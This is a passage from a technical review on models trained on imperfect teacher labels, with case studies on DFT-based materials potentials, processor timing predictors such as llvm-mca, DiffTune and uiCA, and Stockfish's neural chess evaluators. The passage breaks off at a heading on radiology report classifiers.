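The reference values for molecules come mostly from very accurate calculations, and those for the other tests come from measurements. In each row with a DFT result, the students' results are close to those of their own teachers. On surfaces and molecules, the r²SCAN student is also more accurate than a full PBE calculation. Both students are the same network with a different tag, so the change of functional explains most of the improvement. A standard set of empirical corrections reduces the PBE student's formation energy error to 121 meV, but the uncorrected r²SCAN student is still much more accurate.

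r²SCAN still lacks the long-range attraction, and PFP's design would make it hard to learn anyway, because each atom receives information only from neighbours within a limited distance. Shinagawa and colleagues therefore calculate D3 separately and add it to the prediction. This lowers the surface error from 0.27 to 0.21 J/m², about the uncertainty of the measurements. It also overshoots, turning surface energies that were too low on average into ones that are too high.

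Both versions of PFP predict that gold melts at about 830 K and platinum at about 1,570 K. Both values are roughly 500 K too low, but for partly different reasons. Earlier DFT studies reproduced platinum's melting point, so Shinagawa and colleagues attribute that error entirely to poor fitting, which a better functional alone would not correct. For gold, PBE itself gives too low a melting point, and PFP's fitting error lowers it further.

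### Combining several teachers

No functional is best for every material. *Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses the disagreement between functionals to estimate how far a prediction is from experiment. Its system, PET-UAFD, contains five student models, trained on PBE, two PBE variants, r²SCAN, and r²SCAN with D3. The system's prediction is a weighted sum of the five models' predictions, with weights that add up to 1.

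Kellner and colleagues calibrated the weights on reference data for 222 molecules and 44 solids, such as the energy needed to separate a solid into atoms. They fitted a probability distribution over the weights, so each prediction ȳₙ comes with an uncertainty σₙ. Apart from regularisation and a constant, the fit minimises

Σₙ (tₙ − ȳₙ)² / σₙ² + Σₙ log σₙ²,

where tₙ is the reference value. The first sum penalises errors that are large for the stated uncertainty, and the second penalises needlessly wide uncertainty.

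The student models were tested on a different kind of problem, the densities and structures of 21 liquids, mostly molten metals. Three of the five failed to simulate arsenic because they lacked long-range attraction, so the density comparison leaves it out.

| Potential | Mean error in liquid density, g/cm³ |
|---|---|
| Student of PBE | 0.41 |
| Student of r²SCAN | 0.36 |
| Student of r²SCAN with D3 | 0.30 |
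| PET-UAFD, best weights | 0.30 |

Calibration did not make the combination more accurate than its best member. Its benefit is the uncertainty estimate, which was generally larger for liquids whose predictions were further from experiment. Another set of weights from the same distribution had an error of only 0.26 g/cm³, but Kellner and colleagues rightly do not recommend it, because they could identify it only by looking at the test results.

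An effect missing from every functional is also missing from this method's prediction and its estimated uncertainty. Suppose two functionals give 3.0 and 3.4 eV per atom for the energy that holds a solid together, and the measured value is 3.3. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give the right answer. If both functionals give 3.0, any weights that add up to 1 also give 3.0, and the estimated uncertainty is zero. The five functionals in PET-UAFD are closely related, and Kellner and colleagues expect a more diverse set to improve the estimates.

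The trained models can also all leave out something that the quantum calculations include. They compute each atom's contribution only from neighbours within 4.5 Å, so solid noble gases did not form at all. Kellner and colleagues removed these and other outliers from the calibration data, so the uncertainty estimates don't cover such failures.

### Adding measurements

Jha and colleagues first trained their network on the calculated formation energies and then on the 522 measured ones. The second step lowered its error on the 137 held-out compounds from 120 to 64 meV per atom. The same network trained only on the measurements had an error of 327 meV per atom. The DFT labels were therefore valuable despite their errors, because the network learned from them most of what determines a formation energy and then used the measurements to correct the rest.

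The paper reports that the network beat DFT, comparing its 64 meV with a DFT error above 76 meV. But the 76 meV comes from a larger set that includes compounds from the network's training data. On held-out compounds that also appear in each database, the difference is smaller:

| DFT database | Compounds | DFT error, meV/atom | Network's error, meV/atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OQMD | 125 | 78 | 65 |
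| Materials Project | 126 | 71 | 68 |
| JARVIS | 108 | 72 | 71 |

The network was more accurate than OQMD, the database it had trained on, and about as accurate as the other two databases. OQMD is a harder baseline to improve on than plain DFT because its values already include corrections fitted to measured formation energies. Disagreement between measurements also limits how finely the test can rank the methods, since two experimental collections differed by 54 meV on average for 67 compositions they had in common.

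An earlier version of this work, *Enhancing materials property prediction by leveraging computational and experimental data* (Jha, Choudhary and colleagues, 2019), used only a compound's composition, not its structure. Jha, Choudhary and colleagues (2020) reported in *Author Correction* that duplicates in the measured data had slightly inflated the earlier model's accuracy. In the 2022 study, no test entry appears in any training set.

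Researchers have since applied the approach to other data. *Robust and Efficient AI Frameworks for Scalable Material Design and Property Prediction* (2026) further trains DFT-based models on parts of a set of 1,500 measured formation energies, which brings their predictions closer to experiment. It reports the same for band gaps, which determine how a material conducts electricity, but with only ten measurements for training and ten for testing. *Machine learning for improved density functional theory thermodynamics* trains a network to predict the difference between DFT and experiment for alloys.

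A very accurate calculation can also stand in for measurements. In *Accurate and efficient machine learning interatomic potentials for finite temperature modeling*, Della Pia, Shi and colleagues (2025) predicted the energy needed to turn 23 molecular crystals into gas. They chose a functional that agreed well with quantum Monte Carlo, a much more expensive method, and trained a potential for each crystal on about 200 structures. The potentials supplied only the contribution from atomic vibrations, while quantum Monte Carlo supplied the energy of the crystal at absolute zero, about 80% of the total. The results were within about 3 kJ/mol of experiment on average, but most of that accuracy comes from using quantum Monte Carlo, rather than the potentials, for the part of the energy that the functional predicts least accurately.

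### Crystals without perfect order

A standard DFT calculation needs a repeating pattern with a definite element at every position. Many real crystals have no such pattern. In a solid mixture of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same kind of site at random. Crystallographers describe such a site as partly sodium and partly potassium, but a DFT program can't take a mixed site as input. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Materials Project database contains no crystals with this kind of disorder.

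A better functional gives a more accurate energy for each ordered arrangement, but it doesn't show whether the atoms will adopt that arrangement. Randomly mixing two elements in equal amounts lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per shared site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. That is about 18 meV at room temperature and 60 meV at 1,000 K. If ordering lowers the energy by less than this, the atoms will tend to mix.

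The omission of disorder became the subject of a public dispute in 2023. Google DeepMind had listed 2.2 million predicted new crystals in a database called GNoME. Researchers at Berkeley then reported that their robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 new materials out of 58 predicted targets in 17 days, or 43 with human help. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data for all 43 and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the predictions had treated as new ordered ones.

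According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied that A-Lab had made compounds with the right ingredients, but conceded that a human could analyse the X-ray data better. In *Author Correction*, a formal correction to their paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded to the concerns about the identification of the structures and their novelty. Their manual re-analysis supported 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four undecided, according to Briefly's summary, *Author correction*. The correction also clarified that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

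The correction settles the question of novelty largely in the critics' favour. The two sides still disagree about how many structures A-Lab identified correctly. X-rays scatter from electrons, so if two elements have similar numbers of electrons, ordered and disordered crystals can give nearly the same pattern. In such cases, a good match to the predicted ordered structure doesn't prove that the atoms are ordered. Leeman and colleagues argue that a known disordered compound should be the default explanation unless the data rule it out.

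Later work suggests that the problem extends well beyond A-Lab. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) reports estimates from a classifier trained on experimental data to predict which compositions tend to be disordered. The classifier predicts disorder in 80% to 84% of GNoME's compounds. For compounds of three elements, the figures are 59% to 65% in GNoME and 35% to 39% in Alexandria, another large DFT database. So the omission's effect on a database depends on how its builders choose candidates.

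*Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) tested the ordering directly with DFT. It rearranged similar elements in 23 GNoME crystals, picked because they had failed a plausibility check, and in 10 experimental ones. Rearrangement raised the energy by a median of 0.1 meV per atom in the GNoME crystals and 36 meV per atom in the experimental ones. The arrangements were interchangeable below room temperature in 18 of the 23 GNoME crystals and in none of the experimental ones. Because the 23 were picked for failing the check, these results don't show how common such crystals are in GNoME as a whole.

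Another example is TaCr₂O₆, the showcase compound of MatterGen, Microsoft's AI system for proposing crystals. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, describes how the compound turned out to be disordered when chemists made it. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) discusses what is apparently the same material and identifies it as a chromium-rich variant of a known disordered phase. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) therefore advises against automatically counting a predicted ordered structure as new if it is related to a known disordered one.

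DFT can detect disorder if researchers calculate many arrangements of the same atoms and compare them, and a model trained on DFT is fast enough to make this practical. The model then has to rank arrangements whose energies may differ by only a few meV, and Amirian and colleagues warn that a low average error doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. In tests by Mannan and colleagues, the potentials' errors were typically two to three times as large for disordered minerals as for ordinary ones.

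## Processor timing models trained on a simulator or on hardware

Anyone with a processor can time how long machine code takes to run on it, which allows a comparison that materials scientists can rarely make. In 2020, researchers tested three models against the same measured timings. The average error was about 30% for a simulator, 25% for the same simulator tuned to measurements, and 9% for a network trained directly on measurements. The two gaps correspond only roughly to the error from wrong numbers in the simulator's tables and the error from parts of the processor it doesn't model. A year later, a more detailed handwritten simulator had an error of about 1%.

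### The task

A basic block is a short sequence of machine instructions with no jumps. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, often have to choose the fastest of several versions of a block. A timing model predicts the average number of clock cycles per repetition when the processor runs a block over and over. Adding up the times of the individual instructions doesn't give this number, because a modern processor works on many instructions at once.

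In *Ithemal*, Mendis, Renda and colleagues (2018) timed about 1.4 million different blocks on Intel's Haswell processor. The timing took four to five days per processor type, which is fast enough for building a training set but too slow for use in a compiler. Their timing program processed 13 instructions per second, compared with about 500 for the programs that predict timings.

### What llvm-mca models and leaves out

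llvm-mca, a simulator from the LLVM compiler project, uses the processor descriptions in LLVM's compilers. It moves each instruction through four stages. Dispatch reserves space for the instruction in a buffer, and issue holds it until its inputs are ready and the execution ports it needs are free. Each port leads to a group of circuits, such as those for arithmetic. Execution occupies the ports for a set number of cycles, and retirement frees the buffer space.

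These stages need 11,265 parameters for the 837 kinds of instruction in the test data. Two apply to the whole processor: the size of the buffer and the number of micro-operations (the small steps into which the processor breaks instructions) that can enter per cycle. The rest apply to single instructions and include the number of micro-operations, the ports, and the latency, which is the number of cycles before another instruction can use the result. Experts set these values using Intel's manuals and published timings.

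Several mechanisms are missing altogether:

- llvm-mca has no front end, the part of the processor that fetches and decodes instructions.
- It has no slow memory, because it assumes that all data is already in the fastest cache.
- It has no fusion, by which the processor merges certain instructions or micro-operations and handles them as one.
- Its Intel model has no shortcut for clearing a register. Programs often do this by combining the register with itself in an exclusive-or (XOR), which always gives zero, so Intel's processors skip the calculation.

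llvm-mca's processor model is so simplified that some of its parameters have no correct value. For example, an instruction with two results may deliver them at different times, but llvm-mca accepts only one latency per instruction. In *DiffTune*, Renda, Chen and colleagues (2020) set the latencies to values that other researchers had measured on Haswell. The simulator's error was 25% with the experts' values, but 103% with the shortest measured latency for each instruction, 150% with the median and 218% with the longest.

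### Tuning the simulator, or replacing it

DiffTune is a method for choosing the parameters automatically. Gradient descent, the usual way to fit many parameters at once, needs an output that changes smoothly with them, and llvm-mca's output jumps. DiffTune gets around this in three steps:

1. It runs llvm-mca about 2.3 million times on real blocks with random parameter tables, and trains a neural network to predict the output from the block and the table.
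2. It freezes the network and adjusts the table by gradient descent until the network's predictions fit the measured timings of about 230,000 blocks.
3. It rounds the adjusted parameters to whole numbers and puts them into llvm-mca. The network has then done its work.

The network is meant to imitate the simulator llvm-mca, including its mistakes. If the network corrected those mistakes, it would lead to parameters that don't suit the simulator.

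Ithemal was trained on hardware timings, without a simulator. One recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item, turns each instruction into a list of numbers, and a second reads these lists in order and outputs the timing. DiffTune's copy of llvm-mca uses a larger version of the same design but was trained on that simulator's output. With the experts' parameters, a perfect copy of llvm-mca would have the same error as llvm-mca itself.

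Renda and colleagues compared the three approaches on blocks from BHive, a public collection of measured timings. The error is the average difference between prediction and measurement, as a percentage of the measurement.

| Processor | llvm-mca, expert parameters | llvm-mca, tuned by DiffTune | Ithemal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Ivy Bridge | 33.5% | 25.4% | 9.4% |
| Intel Haswell | 25.0% | 23.7% | 9.2% |
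| Intel Skylake | 26.7% | 23.0% | 9.3% |
| AMD Zen 2 | 34.9% | 26.1% | 9.4% |

The expert figure for Zen 2 uses the parameters of its predecessor, since that version of llvm-mca had none for Zen 2.

Tuning lowered the average error on every processor but made the simulator worse at ranking blocks by speed, which is what a compiler mostly needs. The rank correlation with the measurements, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, fell from 0.783 to 0.745 on Haswell and from 0.794 to 0.689 on Zen 2. Ithemal's rank correlation was above 0.85 on all four processors.

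Ithemal is trained on real measurements, but like llvm-mca it still leaves out the time code spends waiting for slower memory. Mendis and colleagues discarded runs with such delays so that their timings would match the handwritten tools' assumptions, and BHive's timings follow the same rule. A network trained on these timings will therefore underestimate how long code takes when it has to wait for memory, as llvm-mca does.

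### Separating parameter error from structural error

Let error(θ) be the simulator's average error with parameter table θ. Then

structural error = the smallest error(θ) that any table can give,

parameter error = error(experts' table) − structural error.

On Haswell, the parameter error is at least 8.8 points and the structural error is at most 16.2%. Renda and colleagues reached an error of 16.2% by tuning only the latencies and keeping the experts' values for everything else. DiffTune's full tuning reached only 23.7%, which would suggest a parameter error of just 1.3 points, so it didn't find the best table. Renda and colleagues attribute this to the size and shape of the search space. The full tuning also switched off llvm-mca's rule for instructions that can use any of several ports, which may also have reduced accuracy.

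A poor search can leave error that better parameter values would remove, so the error remaining after tuning is only an upper limit on structural error. Ithemal's 9.2% error shows that a model given the same blocks can be much more accurate, but not which parts of llvm-mca cause its error.

Individual instructions give firmer evidence. One instruction in the test data adds a register to a number in memory and writes the sum back. When it repeats on the same address, each repetition has to wait for the one before, and the measured time is 5.97 cycles. llvm-mca doesn't represent this dependency and has no parameter that could add it, so it predicts 1.09 cycles. Tuning raised the simulator's latency setting for the instruction from 7 cycles to 62, a value with no physical meaning, but the prediction rose only to 1.64.

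In other cases, adjusting a parameter can compensate for the missing mechanism, as retuning the friction coefficient did for rain. Tuning cut the latency parameter of one XOR instruction from 1 cycle to 0. For a block that uses this instruction to clear registers, the prediction fell from 1.03 cycles to 0.27, much closer to the measured 0.31. The instruction clears a register in 4,047 of its 4,218 uses in the data. In the other 171 it calculates something, and a latency of 0 is wrong.

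Other tuned values mean little because the simulator is hardly sensitive to them. DiffTune set the size of Haswell's buffer to 144, while the experts set it to 192. With the experts' other parameters, any size above 70 gives the same error, because the simulator doesn't model slow memory and so rarely fills the buffer. DiffTune also gave 251 of the 837 instructions a latency of zero, while the experts' table gives only one instruction that value. An engineer who used the tuned table to find out why some code is slow could easily draw the wrong conclusion, even when the predicted total is right.

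### Putting the missing parts back

In *uiCA*, Abel and Reineke (2021) instead wrote a simulator with far more structure. Much of what they needed is undocumented, so they worked it out by running small test programs and reading the processor's built-in counters. They found, for example, how the processor chooses among free ports.

They then simplified one part at a time, which comes close to measuring structural error directly. The table shows the effect on Intel's Cascade Lake for two ways of repeating a block. In unrolled code, copies of the block follow one another, and the processor must decode each one. In a loop, a jump returns to the start of the block, and the processor can often reuse instructions it has already decoded.

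| Version of uiCA | Error, unrolled | Error, loops |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Front end that never causes a delay | 8.6% | 6.2% |
| No fusion of micro-operations | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| No fusion of instructions | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| Random choice of port | 2.4% | 12.2% |

Retuning the remaining parameters might recover some of the loss, so these figures are also upper limits. But just leaving out the front end, which llvm-mca also lacks, raises the error from below 1% to almost 9% in unrolled code.

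### The measurements had faults too

Abel and Reineke also found problems in BHive. For nearly 20,000 blocks that access memory, its Skylake timings were below half a cycle, which is faster than the processor can run them. The timing program gave every register the same starting value, which often made separate memory accesses collide. They removed unsuitable blocks, measured the rest again, and made a second version of the collection with loops.

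These changes reversed DiffTune's result. On the cleaned Skylake blocks, the untuned llvm-mca had an error of 15.4%, down from 26.7%, while the tuned version had an error of 24.5%. DiffTune had probably fitted llvm-mca's parameters partly to faults in the measurements. Ithemal was also trained on the older timings, but it remained more accurate than llvm-mca on unrolled code.

*Facile* (Abel, Sharma and Reineke, 2023) added two more predictors to the comparison: a much simpler way of tuning llvm-mca, and Facile itself, a set of formulas. The table gives the errors on Skylake, along with those of a one-line baseline formula that Abel and Reineke had proposed. For unrolled code, the baseline takes the largest of three numbers: instructions divided by four, memory reads divided by two, and memory writes.

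| Predictor | Error, unrolled | Error, loops |
|---|---|---|
| One-line formula | 17.3% | 10.0% |
| llvm-mca, expert parameters | 15.4% | 12.0% |
| llvm-mca, tuned by DiffTune | 24.5% | 104.9% |
| llvm-mca, simpler tuning | 12.0% | 15.6% |
| Ithemal | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| Facile | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| uiCA | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The simpler tuning lowers the upper limit on llvm-mca's structural error in unrolled code to about 12%. Results on loops suggest that part of the improvement came from making instructions slower to imitate decoding delays, which is the only way llvm-mca can imitate them. Tuning used only unrolled code, where decoding often causes delays, while loops mostly avoid them. The part of the gain that carries over to loops is therefore more likely to be a real correction of the parameters. On Skylake, the simpler tuning reduced the error on unrolled code by 3.4 points but increased it on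 loops by 3.6. On Haswell, it reduced the error by 9.3 points on unrolled code and hardly at all on loops. On Ivy Bridge, the reductions were 9.7 points on unrolled code and 3.9 on loops.

Ithemal also did worse on loops, where even the one-line formula beat it. It had never trained on a loop, and Abel and Reineke had to remove each loop's final jump because Ithemal can't process jumps. They expect that training on better measurements would help, but they couldn't test this because the training set isn't public.

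### Later predictors

Learned predictors have improved since Ithemal. *GRANITE* (2022) represents a block as a graph instead of a sequence and reports an average error of 6.9%. One GRANITE model can learn to predict timing for several processors at once. *CAPSim* (2025) uses attention, the mechanism behind current language models.

On the Intel processors where researchers have compared them, though, careful handwritten models are well ahead. Facile doesn't simulate individual cycles. It calculates how long each part of the processor would need for the block if nothing else held it up, and takes the slowest:

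cycles (unrolled) = max(finding where instructions begin, decoding, issue, ports, dependencies).

The issue term, for example, is the number of micro-operations divided by the number the processor can issue per cycle. Across nine generations of Intel processors, Facile's error is between 0.4% and 2%, and it runs nearly a hundred times faster than Ithemal. GRANITE's trained model isn't public, so Abel and colleagues couldn't run it, but its published errors are several times as large as Facile's.

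This result shows the advantage of knowing the processor's structure, and that knowledge also came from hardware. uiCA and Facile rely on a large database of measurements of individual instructions, and on experiments that isolate one part of the processor at a time. Ithemal had only total times for whole blocks and had to infer everything else from them. Training Ithemal on cleaner data might narrow the gap, but nobody has published that comparison.

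The handwritten approach also takes new expert work for each processor design, and uiCA and Facile cover only Intel Core designs released from 2011 to 2021. *Microarchitectural comparison and in-core modeling of state-of-the-art CPUs* (2024) tested llvm-mca on three newer server processors and found that it predicted 75% of the test programs would run slower than they did, and that 14 predictions were off by more than a factor of two. *WINIC* (2026) automates the measurement of individual instructions on several kinds of processor, and its developers plan to use the results to work out which ports each instruction uses.

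## Chess evaluators trained on a handwritten engine

Learned models have overtaken handwritten ones in chess, though not yet in processor timing. In August 2020, the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, added a small neural network trained on labels from the program's own handwritten rules combined with a search through future moves. The network played better than the rules from the start, and the developers deleted the rules three years later. Adding search makes the labels much more accurate than the rules alone would, but it doesn't correct all of the rules' errors. The best-known errors that remain involve fortresses, positions that stay drawn although one side has far more material.

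### Rules and search

A chess engine needs an evaluation, which turns a position into a number, and a search, which uses those numbers to choose a move. Stockfish's old evaluation, now called classical, combined many chess concepts that experts had written down and tuned using test games. Engines usually give the evaluation in pawns, so +3 is roughly an advantage of three pawns.

The search tries the legal moves, the replies to them and so on, and evaluates the positions at the end of each line. Write e(s) for the evaluation of position s, from the point of view of the player to move. The score after searching k half-moves (moves by one player) is then

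V₀(s) = e(s),

V_k(s) = the largest value of −V_{k−1}(s′) over all positions s′ that one legal move can reach.

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the result. If a line ends in checkmate or stalemate, its score comes from the rules of chess instead of e.

Suppose e only counts material, and White can win a queen by force in three half-moves. Then e gives 0 and V₃ gives about +9. The searched score includes the result of the tactic even though e has no term for tactics.

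### Why the network beat the rules

The network is called NNUE, for efficiently updatable neural network. Developers first used the design for shogi, or Japanese chess. Its inputs are basic facts such as where the pieces stand. A typical move changes few of these, so the program recomputes only part of the network. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network learned from the scores of millions of positions "at moderate search depth". Its targets were therefore V_d for some depth d, not e.

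If a network n matched V_d exactly, a search of D half-moves that used n would return the same score as a search of D + d half-moves that used e. Real networks only approximate V_d, and Stockfish searches some lines much deeper than others, but the gain in effective depth still outweighed the slowdown, even though the engine examines only about half as many positions per second with the network as with the rules.

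In a first test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network scored 63% against the classical one. That is a lead of 93 points on the Elo scale, where a player Δ points stronger should score 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). With more time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89 points.

The algebra for deterministic teachers still holds. The teacher here is the classical evaluation, e, plus a search. The network beat e, but with the engine running a new search on top of the network. These tests don't show that the network by itself beats e plus a search.

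Game results can also enter the labels. Sobczyk (2022), in *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, describes a setting λ in Stockfish's training program that mixes two targets:

target = λ × searched score + (1 − λ) × result of the game.

On a scale where a loss is 0, a draw is 0.5 and a win is 1, a position with a searched score of 0.9 from a drawn game gets a target of 0.8 if λ is 0.75. Adding game results to the searched scores is optional, and Sobczyk's sample command ignores the results by setting λ to 1.

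The training program also drops positions in which the best move is a capture, because networks trained on them turn out worse. Sobczyk doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the right score depends on an exact sequence of exchanges, which a search can easily work out and a small network can't.

### A better teacher, and the end of the rules

Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had switched on 14 June 2021 to a network trained on Leela's data. Leela's networks learn from games that the engine plays against itself, without a handwritten evaluation. For version 14, the Stockfish developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish.

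Sobczyk reports that training a network first on weaker data, such as shallow Stockfish searches, and then on high-quality data, such as Leela's, gives better results than starting with the high-quality data. The materials network of Jha and colleagues also learned from its weaker labels first.

Stockfish kept its handwritten rules for a while in a minor role. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a change in August 2020 that made the engine use the network only when material was fairly even, and the faster rules otherwise. By 2023 the rules added about 2 Elo points and made up roughly a quarter of the program's code, according to the developers' explanation in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. The developers removed the rules that summer, and Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, was the first release without them.

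Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of the project's documentation, puts the classical evaluation about 250 Elo points behind the network by then. That gap overstates what learning alone achieved, because the developers had stopped changing the handwritten rules in 2020 while they kept improving the network and its data.

### Chess without search

Stockfish's network always works inside a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a much larger network could play without one. The Google DeepMind team took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The scoring produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

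They converted Stockfish's scores into winning chances with a standard formula,

winning chance = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.368 × score in pawns)),

and divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bins. Transformers with up to 270 million parameters then learned to predict the bin for a given position and move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected value.

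Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament between these models, their teacher and two engines that learn from self-play. In the rows without search, each engine plays using its value network, which predicts the outcome from a position.

| Player | Search while playing | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move (teacher) | Yes | 2711 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 |
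| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 |
| Leela Chess Zero | No | 2418 |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 |
| AlphaZero | No | 1992 |

The largest transformer is rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish, so its expected score against it is about 9%. Most of the test positions were new to the transformer, so it had learned much, but far from all, of what the search finds. The tournament didn't include Stockfish's own network without search. That would be the fairest opponent, because it would show whether the transformer plays better than Stockfish's own evaluation.

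In fast games on Lichess, the transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because humans resign lost positions while programs play on, because programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

### Failures that did not come from Stockfish

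The transformer has two weaknesses that its teacher doesn't have when it plays.

The transformer can't anticipate a draw by repetition. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, but the transformer receives only the current position. Adding the earlier moves to its input would not be enough, because the labels don't depend on them either. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions and labelled each remaining one once. A transformer that received the history would have learned to ignore it, like the weather sensor in the braking example. The labels would have to come from whole games. Stockfish's own network also evaluates positions without their history, but this does little harm because the search around it keeps track of repetitions.

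The other weakness is that the transformer sometimes fails to finish won games. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate. Ruoss and colleagues discarded that number and converted all of these reports to a winning chance of 100%, so mate in three and mate in five got the same label. In one game, the smallest model had a mate in three and played a move that led to mate in five. Doing this once is harmless, but a player that switches between winning plans at every move may never complete one.

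For games against humans and programs, Ruoss and colleagues patched both problems by hand. If a move would complete a threefold repetition, the program sets its value to 50%, though it still can't plan to avoid being forced into one. If the five best moves all have winning chances above 99%, the program checks them with Stockfish and plays the move Stockfish rates highest. The Lichess ratings therefore measure the program with some help from search in won positions.

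*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) reports the same two weaknesses in SOLIS, a model that picks moves by comparing positions in its internal representation. In one game SOLIS reached a winning position against Stockfish and then allowed a draw by repetition. The problem has more to do with the inputs to such models and the scale of their targets than with any particular architecture.

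### Learning from the results of games

AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, learns from self-play as Leela does. Its value network minimises (z − v)², where v is its prediction and z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). The best prediction is therefore the average result of games from that position. This is the closest that chess comes to direct measurement, because the rules determine z, not an evaluator's opinion. But z is the result of a game between two copies of AlphaZero, so if neither copy can find the winning plan, a won position goes into the data as a draw.

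Training on game results corrected some errors in the handwritten rules. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) analyzes a game that AlphaZero won against Stockfish 8, which still used a handwritten evaluation. AlphaZero was a pawn down and rated its compensation as more than enough, while Stockfish 8 misjudged two positions that proved decisive.

The tournament table doesn't show which kind of training is better. Without search, Leela's network rates 119 points above the largest transformer and AlphaZero's rates 307 points below it, so other differences between the networks matter at least as much as the source of the labels. Ruoss and colleagues warn against comparing the engines directly.

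Monroe and Chalmers (2024) come a little closer to a fair comparison in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. They trained a transformer with 243 million parameters on 500 million of Leela's self-play games. Without search, it reached 2385 Elo, compared with 2299 for the model of Ruoss and colleagues on the same scale. A faster version, which runs the network only once to choose a move, reached 2347 with about a thirtieth of the computation. But Monroe and Chalmers also redesigned how the network represents the geometry of the board, which improved accuracy by itself in their tests on a smaller model. Training the same network on Stockfish's scores would separate the effect of the training data from that of the redesign, but the comparison doesn't include such a version.

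### Fortresses

In a fortress, the weaker side's pieces are placed so that the stronger side can't break through. A human can often see this at a glance. An evaluation based on material gives the stronger side a large advantage. That advantage stays nearly the same in every position the search can reach, because nothing is captured and no pawn gets through, so V₁, V₁₀ and V₃₀ are all close to e. The score changes only when the search reaches the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after 100 half-moves without a capture or a pawn move. A deeper search corrects an evaluation if the error has visible consequences within a few moves, but the error in a fortress has no such consequences.

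Monroe and Chalmers describe a tournament game in which Leela built a fortress against Stockfish from a lost position. Stockfish scored the position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. The formula that Ruoss and colleagues used would turn +7 into a label of 93%, and a student that matched it would learn that a drawn position is almost won. Monroe and Chalmers's transformer, without search, put the probability of a draw at 76% and strongly preferred the only move that holds the draw.

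When this game took place, Stockfish had been training on Leela's evaluations for about two years or more, so the handwritten rules its network first learned from may not explain its mistake. Other possible causes are the network's small size and a filter in the training program. The filter randomly skips some positions whose score doesn't fit the result of the game, which Sobczyk says often helps with Leela's data. A fortress scored +7 in a drawn game is such a position. Skipping it removes a wrong label, but the network then gets no label for the fortress, even if λ would have let the result correct the score.

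In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested several engines on 53 positions that are hard for computers, many of them fortresses or blocked positions. An engine counted as solving a position if its evaluation after searching was close to the correct result.

| Engine | Evaluation | Solved, shorter search | Solved, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | Handwritten | 30% | 32% |
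| Stockfish 15 | Network | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal | Stockfish variant with fortress detection | 54% | 58% |
| AlphaZero | Network trained by self-play | 41% | 45% |

The Stockfish engines and Crystal had 2 minutes per move in the shorter test and 20 in the longer one, and AlphaZero had a comparable amount of search. Stockfish 15 did much better than its handwritten predecessor, so the network did not simply preserve the old blind spot. The test can't show how much of the gain came from the network, because the search had also improved over seven versions. Crystal's fortress code helped a good deal in the shorter test but hardly at all in the longer one.

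AlphaZero never learned from handwritten rules, yet it solved fewer of these positions than Stockfish 15. It struggled because games that start from the normal opening position rarely lead to such fortresses. Zahavy and colleagues tested this explanation on a version of AlphaZero trained with less compute, which solved only 4% of the set. When they started half of its training games from the test puzzles, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96%. It solved 88% of 17 held-back positions that were variations of the training ones, but only 12% of a different set of 17 that were all built around an idea absent from the training set. A network can learn about fortresses from game results, but only about the kinds that occur in its games.

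Self-play engines have trouble with tactics too. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 and Leela, a self-play engine, on a famous composed problem called Plaskett's Puzzle, and Stockfish solved it far more efficiently. The paper attributes this to Stockfish's broad, fast search.

### Stockfish in 2026

The 2026 announcement of Stockfish 18 says that the engine evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", but gives no test scores. It credits changes to the search, including correction history, which adjusts the network's evaluations using patterns found during the search. The improvement therefore came at least partly from outside the learned evaluator, and an engine that used the same network without a search would not benefit from those changes.

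Stockfish 19's network learned from hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish's evaluator still learns from another evaluator's scores, but those scores now come from a larger network that learned from the results of games. The handwritten rules no longer supply any labels, so if the new network still misjudges a fortress, the likelier causes are Leela's labels, the choice of training positions and the network's small size.

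## Radiology report classifiers trained on a rule-based labeller

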